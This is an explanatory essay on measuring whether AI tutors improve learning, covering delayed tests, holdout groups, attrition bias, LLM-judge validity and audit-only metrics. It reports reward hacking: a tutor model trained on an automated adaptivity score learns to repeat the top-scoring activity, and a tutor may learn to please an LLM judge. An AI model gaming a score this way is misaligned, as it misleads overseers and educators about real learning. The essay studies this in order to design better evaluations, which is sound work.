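Udeshi and colleagues found that after a change makes Khanmigo better at withholding answers, some pupils quickly find new ways to coax answers out of it. Its performance on this measure then fluctuates, and the team eventually loses some of each gain. They report this only for giving away answers, not for the cumulative gains in correctness and engagement.

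A short experiment may miss much of this adaptation. In most of Khan Academy's experiments, the software assigns a version to each conversation rather than each pupil, which gives the team more independent data. A pupil may get the strict version one day and the lenient one the next, so she has little reason to work out how to get round the strict one. After the launch, she gets the strict version every time, and her classmates can tell her how to get round it.

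Assigning a version to each conversation also rules out a delayed test, because if a pupil has used both versions, her score twelve weeks later can't show which one taught her better. For the second loop, the maker of the fractions tutor has to keep each pupil on one version throughout, as Khan Academy does when it tests large interface changes.

### The cost of a delayed test

The number of pupils the maker needs depends on the smallest effect it wants to detect. Suppose it wants to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of her group to about the 54th percentile. It tests at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a tutor with no effect would produce a significant result one time in twenty. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of scores it needs from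 each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With d at 0.1, n is about 1,570. If only 30 per cent of pupils come back for the test, the maker has to enrol about 5,200 in each group, or some 10,500 in all.

Marking also takes time, because the definition of sustained comprehension requires each pupil to explain her method to an adult. At fifteen minutes a pupil, 3,140 tests would take 785 hours, or about twenty weeks of full-time work for one person.

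The maker can reduce the number of scores it needs by adjusting for pupils' earlier marks. If last year's marks have a correlation of 0.7 with the delayed scores, the adjustment roughly halves the number needed, to about 800 per group. Assigning whole classes to a version stops classmates from sharing tricks across versions, but it requires more scores because pupils in the same class have the same teacher and tend to get similar scores. With 25 scores from each class and a tenth of the variation lying between classes, the maker would need 3.4 times the unadjusted number, or about 5,300 scores per group from more than 200 classes.

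Halving the effect size d quadruples the required sample size n. A single change to a prompt will rarely produce a gain as large as 0.1 standard deviations twelve weeks later. At Khan Academy's pace, a developer would also run about 22 more experiments during those twelve weeks. A delayed test therefore makes more sense for measuring the combined effect of many changes.

### Keeping some pupils on the old version

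The maker can do this with a randomised holdout. At the start of term, it randomly chooses some pupils to stay on the current version of the tutor while the others receive every change as it launches. At the end of term, it compares the two groups' scores on the delayed test. The difference is the effect of the whole term's changes, including how pupils adapted to them.

Adding up the results of short experiments can greatly overstate the total gain. If a developer tests 40 useless changes on two primary metrics at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about four significant results by chance, two of them apparent gains. If it launched the changes that showed gains and added those gains together, it would report progress that never happened. Real gains are also likely to look too large, because a change is more likely to pass when random variation inflates its result. The paper on Khanmigo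 doesn't explain how the team calculated its cumulative gains, and a holdout would check them directly.

A holdout also accounts for changes in who uses the tutor. Khan Academy's primary metrics improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because only the more motivated pupils practise when no teacher requires it. Someone who compared December with October might credit the improvement to a new prompt. Pupils in a holdout have the same holidays as the others, so comparing the two groups over the same period avoids this mistake.

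Pupils in the holdout miss any real improvements, which is a reasonable objection to keeping them there for long. When the term begins, though, nobody knows whether the changes will help, and the new assistant at Maryland may have harmed students who had access to it. The maker can keep the holdout fairly small. If it tests nine times as many pupils on the new version, about 870 scores from the holdout give the same precision as two groups of 1,570 each. The maker should give the holdout the new version once the delayed test is over, and end the comparison early if either group is clearly doing badly.

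The maker also has to keep the old tutor running unchanged, including its language model. Before the term begins, the maker should therefore check that the supplier won't withdraw the model.

### Pupils who miss the test

Enrolling 5,200 pupils per group makes up for the smaller number of scores, but it doesn't make the pupils who return typical of those who enrolled. Suppose half the pupils in each group are strong and would average 70 on the delayed test, and the other half would average 50. The new tutor teaches no better than the old one but frustrates weaker pupils, so fewer of them come back:

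| | Strong pupils who return | Weaker pupils who return | All who return | Average score of those who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tutor | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60.0 |
| New tutor | 40% | 20% | 30% | 63.3 |

The new tutor seems to have raised scores by 3.3 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, this is about 0.17 standard deviations, more than the gain the trial was meant to detect. Both groups have the same return rate, so comparing those rates would not reveal the problem. A larger trial would produce the same false gain with a narrower margin of error.

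With so many scores missing, the data alone leave the overall pass rate very uncertain. If 30 per cent of enrolled pupils return and 60 per cent of those pass, the pass rate for everyone enrolled could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if all the missing pupils would fail, to 88 per cent, if all of them would pass.

The best remedy is to give the test in an ordinary lesson, where nearly everyone is present whether or not they still use the tutor. If that isn't possible, the maker can choose some of the missing pupils at random, make a serious effort to test them, for instance by visiting their schools, and use their scores to represent the other missing pupils. In the example, pupils with the new tutor who skipped the test would average 58.6. Weighting the two averages by 30 and 70 per cent gives 60, which removes the false gain. Testing 200 missing pupils per group would be enough to reveal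 a bias this large, though correcting it precisely would require testing more.

For the same reason, pupils who stop using the tutor but still take the test should stay in the group the maker assigned them to.

The same problem can occur within a single session. Next-item correctness includes only pupils who go on to another question and try it alone. Suppose 50 strong pupils get 80 per cent of these questions right and 50 weaker pupils get 40 per cent, for an average of 60 per cent. If a new version led half the weaker pupils to ask for help again, the average for the rest would be about 67 per cent, although nobody had learned more. Khan Academy's rule of counting only independent attempts is still sensible, but the team should also track the share of pupils who go on alone and be suspicious of a gain if that share falls.

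### Studies over a school year

Even a careful delayed test reflects the maker's own idea of what pupils should learn, and the maker has an interest in the result. A pilot backed by Britain's Department for Education found that many companies made claims about their educational products, but that most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

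Outside studies can reveal effects that developers did not think to measure. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an example from *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of 52 causal studies by Stanford's AI Hub for Education. After ChatGPT came out, students on an American mathematics platform spent less time on text practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. Their results on text problems also fell relative to graph problems on supervised tests. A developer who looked only at the practice records might have mistaken the time saved for greater efficiency. Findings like this are a good reason to also measure how students perform on supervised, unaided work.

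Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces evaluations involving about 21,000 students in fourteen American states during the 2025–26 school year. Independent researchers compared students who used an AI tool with similar students who did not. The companies and school districts agreed to take part before anyone knew the results. Accelerate, which commissioned the studies, has promised to publish a synopsis of each one, including those with disappointing results. This commitment is valuable because companies could otherwise publicise the studies that favoured them and bury the rest.

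The studies did not assign students at random, which leaves the same doubt about cause as in the Goblins study. Accelerate also chose products that schools had already adopted, so the results may not apply to new ones.

An AI tutor also changes over the course of a year. A developer working at Khan Academy's pace would run nearly a hundred experiments in that time, so the final result would reflect a mixture of versions, most of which would no longer exist. The maker of the fractions tutor should record which version each pupil used and give the outside researchers access to the holdout. The researchers could then judge both whether the tutor had helped and whether the year's changes had improved it.

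### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) presents an attempt to connect all three loops. The company developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, the group that publishes the review of causal studies. The suite has five parts:

- Instructions that change how the model teaches.
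- Classifiers that find moments of learning in conversations and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
- Graders that judge whether the learner achieved her aim and whether the model taught well.
- Graders that follow the same learner over time, including her persistence and how she plans and checks her own work.
- Established tests from third parties, which learners take in ChatGPT before, during and after their access to it, of abilities such as memory, creativity and critical thinking.

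Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations. OpenAI does not offer one formula for combining the results, and expects educators to guide the trade-offs.

OpenAI says the idea came from a randomised trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems with hints and questions. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Two other groups were each offered a different version of study mode and swapped versions between subjects. OpenAI compared the control group with everyone offered study mode, including students who barely used it during the nominal 40-minute sessions.

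In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher, which would turn a mark of 60 into 69. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI mentions technical problems that reduced study time in neuroscience. These might explain the weaker result, but the analysis was still under way when the company published these figures. The exams measured what students knew soon after studying, so the trial provides little evidence of how long the gain in microeconomics lasted. The trial tested study mode, so it can't show whether the suite's own measures are valid.

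OpenAI announced that a study of the suite would follow nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Ivo Visak, who heads the national programme, reviewed its first school year in *Ivo Visak* and reported that more than 9,000 pupils were taking part in the Tartu study. About 12,500 had opened an account with ITI, the programme's learning app, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used it each month in the spring. Visak wrote that these data did not yet support the claim that ITI had improved learning, and he expected the first substantial answers at the end of 2026. In November, Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* quoted the study's leader, Jaan Aru, but gave no results either.

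Pupils rated the app 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it kept asking questions instead of answering theirs. According to *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, about 3,200 pupils used it each week, and some went back to ordinary ChatGPT for quicker answers. ITI's own log can't show whether pupils get their answers elsewhere, even if it records that the tutor never gives them away.

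The programme plans to make the app more flexible. Aru thinks guidance that makes pupils reason step by step is better for learning, even if they don't prefer it. The ratings justify trying shorter questions or letting pupils ask for an explanation first, but not giving up the aim of making pupils think, at least until the Tartu study has results. The programme could test both changes in a couple of weeks. The study's results may be hard to apply to later versions of the app, because the contract with OpenAI ends in February 2027 and the programme is looking for a new supplier.

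### When a company designs its own yardstick

A comment on Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* page questions the validity of, and the intentions behind, a measure that a company has to invent to show that its product works. The timing supports this suspicion, because OpenAI argued that exam scores were too narrow after its own trial with exams found a clear gain in only one of two subjects.

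The argument is still right, since exam scores alone miss motivation and persistence. The suite also includes tests that OpenAI did not write, and OpenAI plans to release it publicly, which would let others examine it. But OpenAI also intends to use the results to improve its models. If it trains or selects models using the suite's graders, the graders' scores become weaker evidence that students are learning, an instance of Goodhart's law.

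Outside exams would therefore have to stay out of training. It would also help if researchers who had no part in designing the suite checked whether its scores predict unaided results months later. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted at the launch that OpenAI had published no long-term results. At the start of the following school year, OpenAI's newsletter *A consequential moment for AI and education* still described research on AI and learning as "early and mixed".

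The maker of the fractions tutor is in the same position, since it wrote its own definition of sustained comprehension. It could ask teachers who don't work for it to write the test questions each term, and have an outside group hold the questions until test day.

### Revising the objective without moving the goalposts

An objective that never changes will eventually reward the wrong things, but a maker that can change it at any time can always declare success. A workable rule is that a result may change how the maker judges the next version of the tutor, but not the version that produced the result. In practice, the maker would:

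1. Write down the objective before each trial, with the findings that would lead to a revision.
2. Report the result under those terms first, even if it now thinks they were wrong.
3. Give a reason for any revision that would hold whichever way the result had gone. "The test contained only sums with equal denominators" is such a reason, and "the test failed to show how good the tutor is" is not.
4. Use the old and new measures side by side on the same pupils for at least one term, so that outsiders can see how much of any improvement comes from the change of measure.
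5. Get agreement from teachers or researchers with no stake in sales before it removes an outcome or lowers a minimum. Adding an outcome needs less protection, provided that the old ones keep their place.

A fault in the scoring, such as an answer key that rejects 2/4 because it lists 1/2, is an exception. The maker should correct it for both groups at once and publish the scores from before and after the correction.

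Suppose the tutor makes pupils keener on fractions but has no effect on the twelve-week test. The maker suspects the test is too narrow because it has no word problems, but first reports that the tutor did not improve sustained comprehension. For the following year, it adds word problems and gives new pupils both the old and new tests. If the tutor's pupils do better only on the new test, the maker can claim a gain on word problems, but it still has to report that they did no better at comparing and adding fractions.

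## What automated scoring misses

Software can mark an answer to 1/4 + 1/6 on its own, but it has more trouble judging a pupil's explanation of her method, her reasons for practising, or the timing of a hint. The maker of the fractions tutor needs to know why each outcome is hard to score, because the remedies differ.

Automated scoring misses some outcomes because they are private. Only a pupil knows whether she is bored or feels stupid, so the system's maker has to ask her. Other outcomes are open-ended. There are dozens of good ways to explain why 1/3 is more than 1/4, and no answer key could list them all, though people can usually recognise a good one.

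The value of a response can also depend on context. The hint "Try twelfths" helps a pupil who has been stuck for ten minutes but spoils the problem for one who was about to think of it herself. An LLM judge given only the conversation can't take into account that a pupil has a test tomorrow or that her teacher explained the same point this morning.

Finally, measuring some outcomes changes them. If a pupil knows that someone is recording whether she chooses to work on fractions in her free time, she may do so to please that person. An AI tutor's behaviour also changes when its maker trains it on a score.

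Better language models should help with open-ended answers, and more information about the pupil should help with context. But neither lets the maker directly observe what a pupil feels, or stops a measure from changing what it measures.

### What makes a score valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. Suppose an LLM judge labels each of the tutor's explanations as good or not. By a good explanation, the maker means one that helps this particular pupil see why the method works. The maker could look for five kinds of evidence:

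- The criteria cover what matters, including whether the explanation deals with the mistake the pupil actually made.
- Adding friendly but empty sentences does not raise the score.
- The score falls when someone swaps in an explanation of a different mistake.
- Teachers who read the same conversations mostly agree with the labels.
- Pupils who receive higher-scoring explanations, in a randomised comparison, do better on an unaided test.

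*ANVIL* (2026), which describes a system that writes analogies for lecturers, includes a test of the third kind. The researchers mixed deliberately bad analogies with good ones and compared an LLM judge's scores with experts'. On a four-point scale, agreement was moderate, at 0.66 and 0.67 on the two criteria, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked only whether an analogy was adequate, agreement rose to 1.00 and 0.81. Validity therefore depends on how a score is used. A judge like this could help a lecturer discard bad analogies but would be less reliable for picking the best of several good ones.

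The fifth kind of evidence is the most expensive to collect. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) notes that a score for a tutor's behaviour can show whether new instructions changed the help students got, but not whether they learned more.

### A score that rose as the teaching got worse

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested what happens when a developer trains a tutor on a plausible score for teaching. They wanted to measure adaptivity, meaning how well a tutor fits its teaching to the learner. They gave an AI tutor short descriptions of learners and asked it to plan five activities for each learner. For each activity, the tutor made five choices from fixed menus, such as how much support to give, from close direction to independent work.

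The researchers used theories of learning to make tables rating how well each option suits each kind of learner and situation. They used these tables to score each choice from −1 to +1, then averaged all 25 scores.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged +0.29 over 2,000 cases. The researchers then tried to improve the 30 cases with the lowest scores. They couldn't retrain Gemini, whose weights are private, so they trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on plans that made the highest-scoring choice every time. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the plans from 1 to 5, without knowing which had changed. Eight high-scoring plans stayed the same for comparison:

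| Cases | Automated score before | Automated score after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

In every case, including 200 that were not in its training data, the trained model made the same choices for all five activities. Repeating them earned the highest possible score because the scoring method treated the learner as if she knew no more at the fifth activity than at the first.

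Suppose the tables scored a guided example at 0.8 for a beginner in fractions, practice with hints at 0.5 and working alone at 0.1. A sensible plan with two guided examples, two rounds of hinted practice and one problem alone would average 0.54, but five guided examples would average 0.8. More accurate tables would not solve this, because repeating the highest-scoring option would still give the highest average.

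The educators noticed the repetition. Two people classified the educators' comments on each plan's weakest aspect. They found complaints about monotony in 19 to 25 per cent of comments on the corrected plans and in at most 3 per cent of comments on the originals. Educators who complained of monotony in the corrected plans gave them an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from the others.

The average score also hid a loss of adaptivity, the quality it was supposed to measure. In the 200 new cases, the trained model gave every learner repeated practice as the main kind of task. Its score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, well below the roughly 0.14 expected from choosing at random, but the average rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because the other four kinds of choice scored higher.

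The researchers tried two repairs. First, they rescored the plans as if the learner made progress from one activity to the next. In most cases, repetition was then no longer the best plan, but the corrected plans still scored slightly higher (0.07) than the originals. Second, they trained models on plans that corrected only one kind of choice and left the others varied. This preserved variety, but the score rose by at most about a third as much.

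The educators may have disliked the plans' generic descriptions as well as their repetition, which could explain some of the fall in ratings. The training plans came with stock descriptions of each choice, and the trained model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions from them word for word. The educators never rated plans from the untrained Qwen model, although its plans scored about the same as Gemini's and were just as varied.

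Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a measure can be valid for describing behaviour and still be unsafe to optimise. Their results show that this score was unsafe to optimise, but not that it was valid. Before any training, the educators rated the lowest-scoring plans as highly as the highest-scoring ones. The score may never have matched what the educators valued, or they may have rated too generously to reveal a difference, since about 90 per cent of those ratings were 4 or 5.

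The maker of the fractions tutor could follow two of the paper's recommendations with little effort. Before training on a score, it can write a lesson that would earn full marks and show it to a teacher, who would immediately notice that the five activities are identical. It can also give the tutor two descriptions of a pupil that differ in one fact, such as whether she already knows what a denominator is, and check that the tutor's choices change.

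### The same help at the wrong moment

Scaffolding is support, usually hints and questions, that a tutor adjusts to the pupil and withdraws as she learns to manage alone. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, used an LLM judge to score both sides of more than 9,000 tutoring conversations. The judge scored how much the tutor scaffolded and how far the student took up its hints and questions. Uptake ranges from −1, when the student ignores the tutor's lead, to +1, when she follows it:

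| Source of the conversations | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| Four collections for benchmarking AI tutors | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three deployed chatbots with instructions to scaffold | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two deployed chatbots without such instructions | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from a collection of Khan Academy conversations filtered for effective use. The other two chatbots instructed to scaffold averaged 0.30 and 0.36. A tutor that does well on a benchmark may therefore meet real students who ignore its questions. More scaffolding did not reliably solve this, since its correlation with uptake was only 0.35 for these three chatbots.

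Low uptake is not always bad. One student may demand the answer to avoid work, and another because they have been stuck for hours and need to move on. Both could type the same message, and a judge given only the chat would give them the same score. Neagu and colleagues recommend giving evaluators information from outside the conversation, such as earlier attempts and time spent on the task.

*TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark from the AI research institute Ai2, is meant to include the context in the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* used it to compare Eduardo with commercial models. Ai2 asked 27 mathematics teachers to mark important moments in 462 transcripts of one-to-one tutoring. At these moments, the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the pupil to reason harder. In one transcript, a tutor asks what 4/4 means and the pupil answers "Four fourths." The tutor could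 say that it equals 1 or ask the pupil to explain further.

At each of these moments, a language model takes over and tutors a simulated pupil for five turns. Automated scoring then compares what the model does with what the teachers thought the pupil needed. The seven models Ai2 tested tended to help too much and seldom pushed for deeper thinking when they were told only to tutor well.

The human tutors in the transcripts pushed for reasoning in only 18 per cent of the moments that called for it. The teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so this figure doesn't mean that AI models teach better than people. Ai2 also warns that its scoring detects pushes for reasoning less reliably than it detects support.

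When the teachers disagreed about a moment, Ai2 used the majority's answer. A two-to-one split therefore counts the same as a unanimous answer, even though either response might have helped when the teachers were split. Ai2 also scored each moment separately, so a model could score well at every one and still wear a pupil out by asking for an explanation each time. Models often pushed by asking pupils to explain an answer, while human tutors used more varied methods and were much more likely to let pupils work alone.

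### When LLM judges and teachers agree

LLM judges can also miss differences between good pieces of work. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems that write classroom activities. An LLM judge gave all three full marks for fitting the learning goal and for active learning, and their total scores differed by less than 7 per cent of the scale. Twenty teachers also scored the activities, and in their written comments they clearly preferred the system in which three AI agents criticised one another's drafts. They praised its activities as creative and ready to use in class.

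The criteria were part of the problem, since the teachers also gave the systems similar scores, averaging 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11. The criteria covered learning goals, interaction and feedback, but not creativity or how much work an activity would save a teacher. The teachers' preference is harder to verify than the judge's full marks because it depends partly on how the researchers interpreted 20 people's comments.

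Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, found much closer agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and eight experienced tutors when they rated 40 replies to pupils' mistakes for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The rank correlation between the model's and the tutors' overall ratings was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) also reports a strong correlation, 0.82, between an expert's scores and those of a judge that had an expert's answer for comparison.

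Several differences between the studies may reconcile these results:

- The 40 replies came from novices, experts and AI systems with different instructions, and they varied widely in quality. The classroom activities in the study by Wang and colleagues were nearly all competent, which left less for a judge to detect.
- A short reply to one mistake is easier to judge than a plan for a whole lesson.
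- Cho and colleagues averaged the ratings of six tutors for each reply, which cancels out much of their individual taste. The averages had a reliability of about 0.8, which implies about 0.4 for a single tutor, so the model would probably have agreed less closely with any one of them.
- A rank correlation ignores leniency. A judge that added two points to every reply would put the replies in the same order but overstate how many were good.

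Agreement was also higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), which matters more to the maker of the fractions tutor. A phrase such as "Good try" can show that a reply is caring, but the reply's usefulness depends on whether the pupil can now correct her own mistake.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) finds that LLM judges come close to human scoring on tasks with a clear structure and explicit criteria, but that researchers have not tested them enough on other tasks. The maker can reasonably use a judge to reject bad explanations and ask teachers to choose among the good ones.

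### People are fallible too

Students misjudge their own learning even when no AI is involved. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in introductory physics at Harvard. The researchers randomly assigned students to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class with active learning. The content and handouts were the same. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less.

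The lecture students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. A repeat the following semester gave the same result. The researchers think students took the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly. If the maker of the fractions tutor chose between versions by asking pupils how much they had learned, it could end up choosing one that explains everything smoothly and leaves them little to do.

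Automated scoring can't simply reverse the ratings, though. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that these more experienced students may have been better at judging their own learning. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to explain early on that struggling can be a sign of learning.

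Experts also disagree. Measures of agreement usually subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was −0.016 among the 20 teachers who scored classroom activities, and about 0 for the original plans in the adaptivity study.

These figures partly reflect how generous the raters were. If two teachers each call nine in ten explanations good at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. When some of the plans in the adaptivity study became clearly worse, agreement rose to 0.27. Including a few deliberately bad explanations would help the maker test whether its raters can recognise poor teaching.

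Teachers sometimes score a conversation differently because they disagree about what good teaching is. One may want the tutor to press a pupil to explain her reasoning, while another thinks the pupil has earned an easy problem. The tutor's developer should have at least two teachers score each conversation and keep each score, since an average would hide the disagreement.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

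Teachers can't read every conversation, but they can read enough to correct an LLM judge's average. Suppose the judge labels 80 per cent of the explanations in 10,000 dialogues good. The maker picks 400 of these dialogues at random, and teachers label them without seeing the judge's labels:

| | Teachers: good | Teachers: not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| Judge: not good | 16 | 64 | 80 |
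| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

The judge labels 80 per cent of this sample good, and the teachers 68 per cent. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is

judge's share in all dialogues + (teachers' share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

which gives 80 + (68 − 80), or 68 per cent. Here the result is the same as the teachers' own figure, because the judge gave 80 per cent both times. If it had labelled 83 per cent of the sample good, the sample would probably have been slightly better than the other dialogues, and the estimate would have been 65 per cent.

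The correction removes a large error but adds little precision:

| Estimate | Share of good explanations | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 dialogues | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| Teachers alone, 400 dialogues | 68% | ±4.6 points |
| Judge with correction | 68% | ±4.2 points |

The judge alone gives a precise but wrong answer. Adding its 10,000 labels to the teachers' 400 narrows the margin only about as much as having teachers read another 65 dialogues. The gain is small because the judge and the teachers disagree about 80 of the 400 dialogues, and the disagreements go in both directions. If the judge had been wrong only by being too generous, there would have been 48 disagreements and the margin would have been about 3.3 points. Giving the judge's labels a weight of 0.6 also narrows the original margin slightly, to about 3.9 points.

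It is realistic to expect people to dispute about one in five of an automated judge's labels. In the study by Neagu and colleagues, two people checked the judge's uptake scores and agreed with 78.9 per cent of them on average. Seeing the judge's scores may have made them more likely to agree.

The maker needs a new sample for each version of the tutor, because training the tutor can change the judge's errors. Suppose the judge labels 88 per cent of a new version's explanations good. Subtracting the old error of 12 points would give 76 per cent, an apparent gain of eight points. But if teachers read a new sample and approve only 66 per cent, the explanations have not improved, and the tutor has probably learned to write in a way that the judge overrates. Khan Academy would likewise need to update its adjustment for its judge's known error rates.

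This method corrects the judge only towards the teachers' opinions. If teachers are also impressed by smooth explanations that leave pupils with nothing to do, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many dialogues they read. The maker can discover this error only by testing pupils.

### Measures to keep for audit

The maker records and examines an audit-only measure but never uses it as a reward, a weight or an automatic launch rule. A guardrail metric, by contrast, blocks any version that crosses a limit, so over many rounds the maker will select versions that stay just within the limit, whether or not they avoid the harm.

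In the adaptivity study, the researchers recorded how often each plan repeated its most common choice, but left this out of the score. In the 30 corrected cases, repetition rose from about half of the choices to all of them, which revealed the failure while the score was still improving. Repetition would make a poor target, though, because a tutor could avoid it by varying its activities at random.

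For the fractions tutor, these measures are good candidates:

| Audit-only measure | What it could reveal | What could happen if the maker optimised it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the same kind of help | A tutor stuck in one habit | The tutor varies its help at random |
| Uptake of hints and questions | Help that doesn't fit what pupils need | The tutor asks trivial questions that are easy to follow |
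| Pupils' anonymous reasons for practising | Pressure, boredom or dependence on rewards | The tutor coaches pupils to give pleasing reasons |
| Teachers' comments on a random sample | Faults that nobody thought to score | The tutor learns to please those teachers |
| An exam that outsiders write | Coaching for the maker's own test | The tutor coaches pupils for that exam instead |

Optimisation can sacrifice any outcome the objective omits, so the maker should have at least two measures of each important outcome and hold one back for audit. For motivation, it could select versions by how many pupils choose fractions in their free time, and hold back the questionnaire about their reasons. For comprehension, it could use its own twelve-week test in the objective and hold back the outside exam. If it has only one usable measure of an outcome, it may do better to give that measure a small weight,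 as the economics of incentives suggests for work that is hard to measure, and rely on teachers to notice what the measure misses.

Measures meant only for audits can become targets by accident. If a developer rejects every version that does badly in an audit and keeps trying until one passes, it is selecting for good audit results. The developer should audit only the few versions it might launch, and the auditors should describe the faults they find instead of giving a score that the developer could try to raise. Once an audit measure has led the developer to reject several versions, the developer should treat it as part of the objective and reserve a different measure for audits.
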